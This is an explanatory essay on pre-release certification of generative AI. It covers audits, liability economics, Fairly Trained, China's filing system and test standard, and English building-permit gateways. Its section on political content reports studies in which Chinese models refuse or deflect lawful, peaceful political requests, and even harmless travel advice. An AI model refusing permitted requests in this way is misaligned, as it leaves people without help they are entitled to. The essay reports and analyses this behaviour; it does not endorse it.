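# Certifying generative AI tools before they publish: outside inspection, permits and pre-market approval

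## What it means to certify an AI tool before it publishes

Certification of a generative AI tool is a written statement by an outside body that the tool, or the company behind it, meets a published code of requirements. A maker may seek certification voluntarily, as a label that helps sell the product. A government can also make approval compulsory and forbid a tool to produce text, images, audio or video for the public until an authority has reviewed the evidence and agreed. This is called pre-market approval. Most countries require it for new drugs, and China requires a form of it for public generative AI services. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether it suits software that answers differently each time.

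A local news site, for example, might use software to generate articles. Every night the software collects council minutes, police logs and match results, and passes them with the site's standing instructions to a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text. The software then runs the drafts through a filter for offensive words and posts them. An editor reads some of them. One morning the site reports that police have charged a named shopkeeper with fraud, but the police log lists the shopkeeper as the person who reported it.

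An inspector could have examined at least four things beforehand to try to prevent this. A certificate for one of them is weak evidence about the others.

### The model, the tool, the company and the article

The model is the trained network, which many other tools may share. An inspector could test how well it reads police logs in general, or ask where its training data came from. What is called "the model" can also be several networks. Fairly Trained is a non-profit that certifies how AI companies obtain training data. Its *Updating our individual model certification* describes an image generator built from three networks, each with its own function and often its own training data. Fairly Trained therefore lets companies certify models one by one.

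The deployed tool is the product people use, which includes the model and its instructions, filters, data sources and settings. To test it, the inspector would feed old police logs into the site's own system and compare the drafts with the logs. This test comes closest to checking what readers get, but the result holds only for that configuration. If the site rewrites its instructions to ask for livelier openings, the error rate may change.

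An inspector could also examine the company's procedures rather than the software. The Alliance for Audited Media, a non-profit that audits media companies, already does this for publishers. Under its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide*, a publisher completes a checklist and sends in documents. The Alliance then reviews the publisher's AI policy, content licences, staff training and human oversight, and checks a sample of AI-generated content for the required labels. It gives publishers time to fix any gaps, names only those that pass, and repeats the review each year. None of the code's eight headings includes a test of whether the articles are true. The trade magazine Editor & Publisher was the first publisher to pass, as the Alliance announced in *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification* (2026). The magazine's editor-in-chief said the useful part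 was comparing written policy with daily practice. That kind of review might have helped the shopkeeper if it had led the site to send every crime story to an editor.

Last, someone could approve each article. Newspapers have always done this, and the person who does it is an editor.

An editor can read an article before approving it, but an inspector has to certify a generator before it has written most of its articles, so the certificate can only be a claim about how often the tool makes errors. Suppose the inspector runs 300 old logs through the tool and finds no serious error. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. A site that posts 50 articles a day could then publish a serious error every other day without breaking any condition of its certificate. To rule out a rate worse than 1 in 10,000, the inspector would need about 30,000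 drafts without a serious error, and someone would have to compare each one with its source. If an editor instead read every article before publication, the site would not need to rely on an estimated error rate, and a poor generator would waste the editor's time without misleading readers. But the site would lose most of the saving for which it bought the generator.

### Who checks, and who checks the checker

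An inspection directly examines a product or site at a given moment against stated requirements, as in running the 300 logs. An audit systematically checks whether an organisation's records, practices and claims meet stated requirements. An auditor might ask for the site's log of corrections and check whether editors read the share of articles that the policy promises. Certification is the statement that follows. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines it as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, or its personnel, systems or products, meet specified objective standards, typically by issuing a mark or label.

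Certifiers distinguish three parties. A maker that tests its own generator is the first party, a news site that tests a generator it means to buy is the second, and a body independent of both is the third. Only third-party statements count as certification here. Such independence is harder to find than it may seem. BSI, the British standards body, has noted that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, but that AI developers themselves provide many of these services.

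Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and independent. For example, one outlet's certificate under the Journalism Trust Initiative, a scheme for news outlets, names the Alliance for Audited Media as certifier. Readers with a complaint about the outlet go first to the outlet and then to the certifier. They may take complaints about the certifier to its accreditation body.

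These upper layers are new for AI and cover less than their names suggest. BSI helped to write ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that audit AI management systems (a company's policies, roles and risk reviews). The accountants' institute ICAEW warned in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* against treating it as a standard for every kind of AI audit. An auditor who meets it is qualified to judge how the news site governs its generator, but someone else has to decide how many misread police logs are too many. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group thought that government must do so, because standards committees are a poor place to decide what society wants from AI.

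### The case for checking first

The simplest argument for outside certification is that buyers cannot judge the product. A fluent false article looks just like a fluent true one, and a site that tries a generator for an afternoon will see few of its rare failures. In *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, Forum AI compares users with Americans who bought canned meat before the food law of 1906, when good and bad cans looked identical. Forum AI has an interest in certification because it evaluates models for political bias, but that does not affect its point that buyers lack information.

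Speed also matters because other sites can copy the fraud story within minutes, and a correction the next day will miss many of the story's readers. If a hundred sites use the same generator, the same fault can appear on all of them before anyone traces it.

AI makers mostly evaluate their own tools. The leading laboratories test their models and sometimes bring in outsiders, but consumers and governments have to take the results on trust, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* notes. Self-testing can fail even when the maker is honest. Forum AI gives the example of an American medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, whose maker had tested its appearance, fragrance and flavour but never its safety.

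These arguments support an outside check more strongly than a legal bar on release. Forum AI itself wants private certifiers. Its examples, from food to aircraft, are products that can kill people when they are bad, which is a different kind of harm from a false article about a shopkeeper.

### Suing afterwards: Shavell's four tests

The alternative is to let anyone publish without permission and make them pay for the harm they cause. The prospect of paying gives the maker a reason to take care. The legal economist Steven Shavell made the classic comparison of the two methods in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984). He named four things that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to administer.

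Differences in knowledge usually favour liability over regulation. The news site knows that it covers crime, that its police logs are messy and that its editor leaves at six. An authority that writes one standard for all article generators knows none of this, so it will ask too much of a site that prints only match results and too little of one that names suspects. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), considers an exception that fits AI rather well, in which a component of risk is common to everyone and visible only to the regulator. A body that has tested forty generators may know how often they confuse victims with suspects, while a small site that has bought one of them does not. If the site underestimates the risk, the threat of a lawsuit will not prompt enough care.

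The questions of payment and suit work together, and the companion paper has a simple formula for them. Let *x* be what the site spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of a harmful article at that level of spending, and *h* the harm in money. Society as a whole does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. The site, if it faces only lawsuits, minimises something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

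Here *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the value of the site's assets. Suppose the fraud story does $1 million of harm, the site has assets of $200,000, and one victim in ten sues. The site's expected cost from the article is $20,000, a fiftieth of the real damage. Suppose also that $5,000 spent on extra editing would cut the chance of such an article by five percentage points. The editing would save society $50,000 but save the site only $1,000, so the site does not buy it.

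Courts could in principle correct for the missing lawsuits. Under the rule in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), they would divide the damages by the probability of liability, which here means multiplying them by ten. The increase would have no effect on a site that could not have paid the original sum. The company that trained the model may be far richer, but the site chose the topic, the instructions and the amount of editing, so the shopkeeper would have to show whose failure caused the harm.

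How likely a lawsuit is depends on the kind of error. The shopkeeper is one identifiable person with a grievance and a clear loss. If an article instead gives the wrong deadline for a tax rebate and costs 5,000 readers $20 each, the total loss is $100,000, but no single reader has a reason to hire a lawyer. Even people who do sue technology companies have had little success in court, according to *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025). Sharma proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, which would add people to the list of what could be approved in advance.

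Administrative costs are a reason both for and against inspection. Shavell cites estimates that legal and related costs in liability cases come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only when something has gone wrong, whereas inspection costs money for every tool, including harmless ones. If a thousand small sites each paid $5,000 a year for an inspection, the total would be $5 million a year, and the inspections would have to prevent five articles as bad as the fraud story each year to break even.

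By these tests, liability looks adequate for a solvent publisher that defames someone with the means to sue, but weak for small operators and for harm spread thinly over many readers. Shavell concluded in the companion paper that liability and a minimum standard often work best together. Everyone must meet the standard to operate, and everyone stays liable for harm. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because liability leads the riskier parties to do more than it requires. Combining the two has no advantage when injurers would always face suit and could always pay, since the standard is then unnecessary, or when lawsuits are so rare or assets so small that liability adds nothing to the standard.

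Certifiers like to offer reduced legal liability, which Forum AI lists among the attractions of a certificate. In Shavell's model this would be a defect, because the modest standard is acceptable only when backed by the threat of a lawsuit. The model also counts only the cost of care and the cost of accidents, leaving out the loss to readers when an article is delayed or abandoned. In many countries, free speech law also limits a government's power to delay or block publication.

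### Two ways to be wrong

Any test with a pass mark can approve a bad tool or reject a good one. Suppose 100 article generators apply and 10 of them are bad. A test that catches eight in ten bad tools and wrongly rejects one in ten good tools will approve 2 bad tools and reject 9 good ones. More than half of the 17 rejected tools would be good. A higher pass mark would catch more bad tools but also reject more good ones.

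Certifying a bad tool is a more visible error than rejecting a good one. A shopkeeper harmed by a certified tool can talk to reporters, but nobody can point to the accurate council reports that a rejected generator would have written. An inspector who cares about reputation will therefore probably lean towards refusal, although a certifier paid by applicants is tempted to approve.

It is hard to estimate how large the two errors are for language models. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) announced a review by 42 researchers, which found that many tests of these models' capabilities and safety lack scientific rigour. A compulsory pass mark on such a test would stop some tools and release others for reasons largely unrelated to the harm they do.

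### Two early positions

In *Living guidelines for generative AI*, published in the journal Nature in October 2023, Bockting, van Dis, van Rooij and colleagues argued for an independent scientific body to test and certify generative AI before the technology damages science and public trust. The article came out of summits on AI in research at the University of Amsterdam, according to Bockting's website. The proposal stands out because scientists would do the testing, rather than a regulator or a commercial auditor.

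Five months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, decided against requiring certification for all AI. It had asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the part of its report on certification, it judged a universal requirement impractical because AI was likely to end up inside products and processes of every kind. The security firm Trail of Bits had pointed out that common definitions of AI do not separate it from other software, so a general licence for AI would become a licence for software. NTIA did accept that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that they work as claimed, and it thought a voluntary certificate could help buyers if the scheme was rigorous and independent enough.

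The comments NTIA collected cover most of the later debate. OpenAI supported licences for the most capable future models. Engine, which represents start-ups, predicted a "regulatory moat" around large companies. ICLE observed that having to get permission could delay even fixing errors in a product already on the market. For the news site, that would mean leaving a known fault in place while it waited for approval. CDT, a digital rights group, objected that a check before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it.

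NTIA objects to universal certification, but its objection leaves room for a mandatory check on a narrower class of systems. Some commenters wanted one for high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other tools run on. A local article generator is unlikely to qualify as high-risk, though it might well run on a model that does.

### A certificate with a narrow code

Fairly Trained, a label for generative AI launched in January 2024, certifies that a company did not use copyrighted work without a licence to train its models. The label works largely because it covers so little. *New Nonprofit Launches to Certify Copyright Friendly AI Practices* (Publishers Weekly, 2024) covered the launch, by which time Fairly Trained had already certified nine companies.

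Fairly Trained's one-page code, *Licensed Model Certification*, requires all training data to be under contract with a rights holder, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. The same conditions apply to any third-party model in the product and any model that generated synthetic training data. The company must also have a robust process for checking the rights to its data and another for keeping records of what it used. A developer that relies on fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without consent, cannot qualify.

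Fairly Trained reviews a written submission from each applicant and sometimes asks for more information. Applicants pay a first-year fee, which is $650 for a company with revenue under $100,000 and $6,500 for one with revenue above $10 million. Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate annually. According to its *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*, it expects companies to report any change in their data practices between reviews that would make them lose the certificate. It can also withdraw a certificate without a refund if new information comes to light. This method is closer to an audit of documents than to an inspection, and it depends a good deal on the applicant's candour.

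The scheme is small but still running, and Fairly Trained was inviting applications in August 2026. Its list of certified models had 13 entries in December 2025. Twelve of them make or work with music, sound or voices, and the other, KL3M, offers foundation models for businesses. A company that fails certification or never applies can still release its product. Our news site could build its generator on a certified model and be in a strong position on copyright, but the generator could still accuse the shopkeeper of fraud.

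## China's filing system for public generative AI

Fairly Trained's label is voluntary, but in China a company usually has to file a chatbot or image generator with the state before offering it to the public. Officials can take down a service if the company skips this step. The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but the procedure for generative AI involves a good deal more than that.

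China's filing system is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the Measures jointly in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that other businesses reach through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). They do not apply to a laboratory's research or to a tool that only a company's own staff use. News, publishing and film have separate rules, so a Chinese counterpart of our news site would have to follow those as well.

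Article 17 requires filing only for public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could sway what many people think or bring people together to act. The Measures do not define the phrase. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) interprets it broadly and lists translation tools, coding assistants and customer-support functions among the products that may be covered.

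The provider remains responsible for what happens after filing. Article 9 holds it responsible as the producer of the generated content, and Article 14 requires it to stop and remove illegal output, retrain the model and report the matter. This resembles, on paper, Shavell's combination of a minimum standard with liability, but the Measures themselves provide for penalties from regulators, and the shopkeeper would have to seek damages under other laws.

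### From self-assessment to filing number

The provider does most of the testing and paperwork. According to Sabio's guide for AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with filings, the process begins at the office of the Cyberspace Administration in the provider's home province. Provinces differ in what they require, and no public checklist covers them all. The provider documents its model, its training data, and the licences or contracts behind the data. It tests the model for unlawful output, discrimination, privacy breaches, errors and excessive refusals, and writes up the results as a safety assessment. It also needs user terms, a complaints channel and working content filters.

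The company then gives officials stable test accounts with access to all the relevant functions and names a technical contact to answer questions. Officials may try the product themselves. Sabio says applications often stall because the product does not match the paperwork, for example when the assessment describes a filter that is missing or does not work. The company must fix the fault before the review can continue.

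If the service passes review, the Cyberspace Administration of China lists it and the company receives a filing number. The company must display the number and the model's name prominently or on the product's details page, according to the agency's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Officials mostly review evidence from the company's self-assessment, and they inspect the product directly only when they use the test accounts. Neither the Measures nor the technical standard specifies how many questions they must ask it. The Measures do not require the provider to hire an independent laboratory. The Cyberspace Administration is a third party in the commercial sense, but it is part of the government whose authority and image the rules protect.

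In practice, officials more or less have to agree before a launch, although Article 17 does not state this. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as requiring government approval before release. A national enforcement campaign in 2026 targeted failure to file, among other things. Providers bear the cost of preparing, and some pay for coaching. Woo reported for the Wall Street Journal, in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass.

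### Thirty-one risks and their pass marks

The published code is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The T means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, and Sabio calls it the current technical baseline. The AI companies Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities, state cybersecurity bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

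The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and sets a minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
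| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, unauthorised use of a likeness | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or unhelpful answers in medical or financial information services | 20 |

The provider builds its own test materials. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the political group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and must update the library weekly. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. It must update all three banks at least monthly.

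The checks start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the provider samples it, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the provider samples the data again and must then filter all of it. For each mode (text, images, audio or video), people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% of them must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable.

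The pass mark for the model's outputs is lower. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from the main bank, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000 more draws. In each case, 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The questions are written around those risks, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so a model that passes will probably give a smaller share of unacceptable answers in ordinary use. The standard also defines model-generated content as raw, unprocessed output, so a filter may catch some of the bad answers before a user sees them. The 90% figure therefore measures the model and is a weak guide to how the deployed tool behaves.

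The tester scores refusals separately, using at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer, so it fails if it refuses 16 of 300 harmless questions. The harmless questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported in 2024 that regulators had introduced the 5% cap to keep chatbots from evading every political topic. Without the cap, the easiest way to pass would be to build a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

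Only the 90% pass mark for outputs and the 5% ceiling for data sources are in the main text. The others come from an appendix of reference methods. The minimum question banks are also much smaller than the ones companies reportedly had to prepare earlier. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer, about half of which were on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

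One weakness of the 90% pass mark is that it pools all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum 20 on defamation, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about ten. A model that defamed someone in all ten would lose only one percentage point and could still pass. The same is true of any single political risk, but the keyword library and the refusal test also cover the political and discrimination groups, while neither needs to cover defamation.

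Ordinary mistakes get even less attention. Gross inaccuracy counts as a listed risk only for specific services with higher safety requirements. For other services, the provider must take technical measures to improve accuracy. The assessor checks that these measures exist, but there is no minimum share of statements that must be true.

### Two travel chatbots through the system

Suppose a travel company downloads an open model, which anyone may copy, and trains it further on 200,000 pages of guidebooks and forum posts. This fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which, according to Sabio, puts the chatbot on the route to full filing, even though somebody else built the original model.

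The company samples each forum and drops one where 6% of the posts are unacceptable. Its staff read 4,000 pages, of which at most 160 may be unacceptable, and its software checks 20,000, of which at most 400 may be. The company can run these checks on its own pages, but it is harder to account for the text another developer used to train the original model. Sabio lists documenting overseas training data among the common difficulties for foreign companies.

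The company then writes its question banks and runs the tests. Because its model is specialised, it may leave subjects unrelated to travel out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but the standard then requires it to put them in the bank of questions the model should refuse. A specialised chatbot can thus comply by declining to discuss the political system, for example. Next, the company files with the provincial office, provides test accounts, probably makes a round of corrections, and has its service listed. It may also need to file its algorithm separately, which Chinese practitioners call "double filing".

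A rival company sends its customers' questions through an API to a model that a large developer has already filed. It adds instructions about tone and lets the model look up train timetables, but does not alter the weights. This company can usually take the lighter route of registration. The local office of the Cyberspace Administration handles it and issues a launch number, and the company displays that together with the name of the underlying model. It remains responsible for its own content controls, privacy practices, complaints channel and labels on AI-generated content. (Since September 2025 a separate mandatory standard has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. European law has marking rules of its own.)

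Registration saves the state from testing the same model hundreds of times. But the rival's instructions and timetable data can cause errors that no test of the underlying model would find. Sabio says a chatbot that looks things up in outside documents can often still be registered, depending on its design and the local office. A material change to the model's safety layer would probably require full filing. If the rival connected its chatbot to an overseas model that nobody has filed in China, it ordinarily could not register.

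### When the model changes

The standard leaves most updates to the provider, which must have a safety strategy for updates and a procedure for repeating its safety assessment in-house after "important" ones. A visiting assessor later checks that each important update has a record. The standard's list of definitions doesn't include "important", so the provider has considerable room to decide that an update is minor.

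Providers do report some changes to the authorities. Article 17 of the Measures covers new filings, modifications and cancellations, and Sabio advises companies to complete a change procedure whenever the filed information changes. For example, the Cyberspace Administration listed Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI functions, for phones in July 2026. The filing was extended to tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline carried alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

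Such changes seem to be rare. For September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration reported one altered filing, when more than 1,100 services were already on its list. Very likely more than one of those services changed in a way that mattered to safety. Some providers may file a new version as a new service, but most updates probably go live after only an in-house test.

This arrangement avoids the delay to repairs that ICLE warned the NTIA about, since a Chinese provider can repair its chatbot the same day. A change that makes the chatbot worse can take effect just as quickly. The safeguards against this are the provider's own monitoring, user complaints, and a possible later inspection under Article 19, which requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to officials who ask.

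### Growth of the register and the 2026 campaign

The register has grown quickly, and the lighter route has grown faster than the full one.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for the first two dates follow from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio gives those for June, and the Cyberspace Administration's notice gives the latest. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 new filings in January and February 2026, and the number rose to 133 in September and October. The official notice omits how many applications officials refused and how many companies gave up, so it can't be used to calculate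 a pass rate.

Many AI products did not comply with the rules. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against abuses of AI. Its first targets included models whose providers had not filed or registered them, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is almost nine times the number of services and applications that had completed either procedure by the end of June. The comparison is rough because an agent can be a very small product and Xinhua does not say how many of the 14,000 lacked a filing.

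App stores now help enforce the filing rules. Xinhua reports that Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its store's review. Such checks may matter more to a small developer than the legal penalties. Article 21 allows warnings, orders to correct and, in serious cases, suspension of the service, but a store that requires a filing number can keep an app from most of its potential users without any official action. Services from abroad are harder to penalise, and Article 20 allows technical measures against them, which in practice would mean blocking.

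The campaign's second phase mainly targeted AI-generated content. Officials reported removing more than 5.61 million items and acting against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Examples include invented disaster scenes, face-swapped videos of public figures, and violent cartoons aimed at children. Some platforms also hosted AI characters that produced obscene conversations.

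### Political content

The standard lists political content first among its risks, and outsiders have tested Chinese models most closely in this area. Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

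When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Censorship also affected harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

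These rates can be consistent with the 5% cap on refusing harmless questions, because the cap applies only to questions that the provider has already judged safe. The provider chooses the questions in both refusal banks, so it can put a question about a jailed journalist among those to refuse or leave it out altogether.

Whether the filing system causes the refusals is harder to establish. Pan and Xu found much smaller gaps between Chinese and other models on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes a general difference in technical quality a less likely explanation. The language of the question also mattered less than the origin of the model, so training on Chinese text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect and refused least of the four. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is only one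 model, and its academic origins might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish a causal link.

A newer experiment isolates the political pattern better. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, including recent versions of Qwen and Kimi, refused 86% of the English requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China.

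The models also refused about 33% of requests that only expressed a view, but 60% of those that would help people act together. Even for activity that supported the government, refusals rose from 24% to 54% when the request involved mobilising others. This pattern closely matches the "capacity for social mobilization" that decides which services have to file, though the study cannot show that developers worked from that phrase.

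The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without any call to organise. Three of the four could distinguish criticism from mobilisation, correctly labelling it as non-mobilising 95% of the time when asked in Chinese to classify such requests instead of carrying them out. One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is that developers make their models refuse too much because a forbidden answer carries a larger penalty than a needless refusal. A 5% cap tested on the provider's own questions would do little to change that incentive.

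In the study by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy, so sensitivity to China is not unique to Chinese developers. The researchers also tested whether Chinese models are stricter about politics in general by comparing political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests. However, shuffling the national labels among the eight models produced a difference at least as large about a quarter of the time, and the difference vanished when the researchers left out two American models. The evidence that Chinese models are especially sensitive to domestic politics and mobilisation is much stronger than the evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general.

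In Chinese, the models deflected more often than they refused. They sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified answers in 23% of political cases, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counts only explicit refusals would miss these answers. Deflection could help a model stay under the 5% cap, although Liu and colleagues did not test whether developers use it for that purpose.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. It cautions that a refusal can simply mean that the model does not know the person. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. Training data is one likely source, since models learn partly from Chinese state media. Fortune (2026), reporting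 on research into this source, noted that the effects may extend to Western models, but that the research did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated those models. So some of the bias in Chinese models would probably exist without any filing rule. Training data alone less easily explains why a model helps with a petition in Canada but refuses the same petition in China.

### Speed and other harms

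The filing system has not stopped companies from releasing products. The register quadrupled between the end of 2024 and October 2026, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that, by Pan and Xu's account, matched the most advanced American ones at a fraction of the cost. Beijing's authorities said in February 2026 that individual guidance had cut the average filing time to two months and that 216 models had been filed in the city, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

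Two months is still a real delay for a product that might otherwise launch at once. Sabio warns that a full filing can take several months if the model needs repeated tests, and that there is no national time limit. Foreign companies must also find a suitable Chinese entity to apply. The evidence lacks a comparison with similar companies that did not have to file, and a count of products whose makers never applied. The register could be growing even while many launches are delayed or abandoned, and large developers can presumably bear the burden more easily than small ones.

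There is even less evidence on harms other than political speech. The standard covers discrimination, privacy, copyright and defamation, and some providers must have improved their data and filters to meet it. In July 2026 Xinhua credited companies with better filters, checks for manipulated training data and measures to stop people using AI to write viruses. These official accounts describe what companies did but don't measure whether users suffered fewer harms.

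The millions of items that officials removed in 2026 show that fakes, impersonation and sexual content remained common three years after the Measures took effect, but not whether the filing system reduced them. Xinhua does not say whether people made the items with filed, unfiled or foreign tools, and there is no count of what would have appeared without the filing system. More removals can also mean that officials searched harder. Some of the failures would be hard to prevent at the filing stage, because a face-swapping tool may pass every test on its provider's question bank and still help a user impersonate a celebrity.

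The standard's translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that the stricter provisions can be enforced when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so often. The training-data rules seem especially hard to enforce. A provider must obtain consent for any personal information in its training data, but the appendix requires an assessor to check only 4,000 items for violations, or one in 250,000 for a dataset of a billion documents.

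## Building permits and staged inspection

Chinese AI companies mostly test their own products and decide which updates are important. Builders have less discretion under building control. An official reads the plans before work starts, can visit the site while the work is still visible, and signs a certificate before anyone moves in.

Before building a new house, the builder submits drawings and calculations, and a reviewer checks them against the building code that the local or national government has adopted. If they pass, the builder gets a permit, and an inspector visits at set stages. The inspector checks the foundation trench before the concrete goes in, the drains before soil covers them, and the frame, wiring and insulation before the plasterboard goes up. The builder can add a missing bolt in minutes while the frame is exposed, but may have to open a wall to add it a month later.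 After a final visit, the authority issues a completion certificate.

Staged inspection suits a building because people will live in the same structure the inspector examined. A house stays at one address, and its foundations will be much the same in thirty years. The builder also goes through the process only once, so even a slow and expensive inspection adds little delay or expense per year of use.

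England's building code consists mostly of broad requirements, with official guidance on how to meet them. For example, a building's external walls must adequately resist the spread of fire. Broad requirements let builders use new materials, but somebody has to judge whether a particular wall is good enough.

### The gateways for high-rise buildings

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Parliament later passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a stricter regime for "higher-risk" buildings. Wilkins Safety (2023) summarises the definition as a building at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. Developers of smaller buildings can choose between the council and a private inspector, but the Building Safety Regulator, a public body, is the only building control authority for higher-risk buildings.

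A new tower has to pass three gateways. Gateway 1 is part of the planning system. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) describes gateway 2 as a mandatory stop/go point before construction and gateway 3 as the final check before people can use the building.

The detailed rules are in *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, in force since October 2023. At gateway 2, the client (whoever commissions the building) submits documents including plans, a fire and emergency file, a declaration that the people doing the work are competent, and a plan for handling changes. The regulator consults the fire authority and must approve the application unless it finds one of the listed faults, such as plans too vague to judge. If the client consents, the regulator can attach conditions to its approval, for instance that work stops at a certain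 point until the regulator has approved a further drawing.

During construction, the regulator can order the client to report when the work reaches a given stage and to leave specified work uncovered for a set period. At gateway 3, the main contractor and designer declare that they have carried out their duties, the client hands over a log of every change, and the regulator must inspect the finished building. The regulator must state on the completion certificate that it is "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" that the building meets the rules, and an AI certificate would need this caveat even more.

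### Three kinds of change

The English regulations sort changes to an approved building project with long lists.

| Category | What has to happen before the change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable | The contractor logs it and the client has the affected documents revised | Swapping a product for another within the same approved specification |
| Notifiable | The client also notifies the regulator | A new layout inside a flat, new openings for pipes, a product with an equal or better fire classification |
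| Major | The client also applies for approval and waits for it | Changes to the external wall, staircases, structure or number of storeys, or a product with a worse fire classification |

Each log entry includes the name of the person recording the change, the reason for it, any advice taken, and an explanation of why the building will still comply. The regulator can move a type of change into a stricter category for a particular project.

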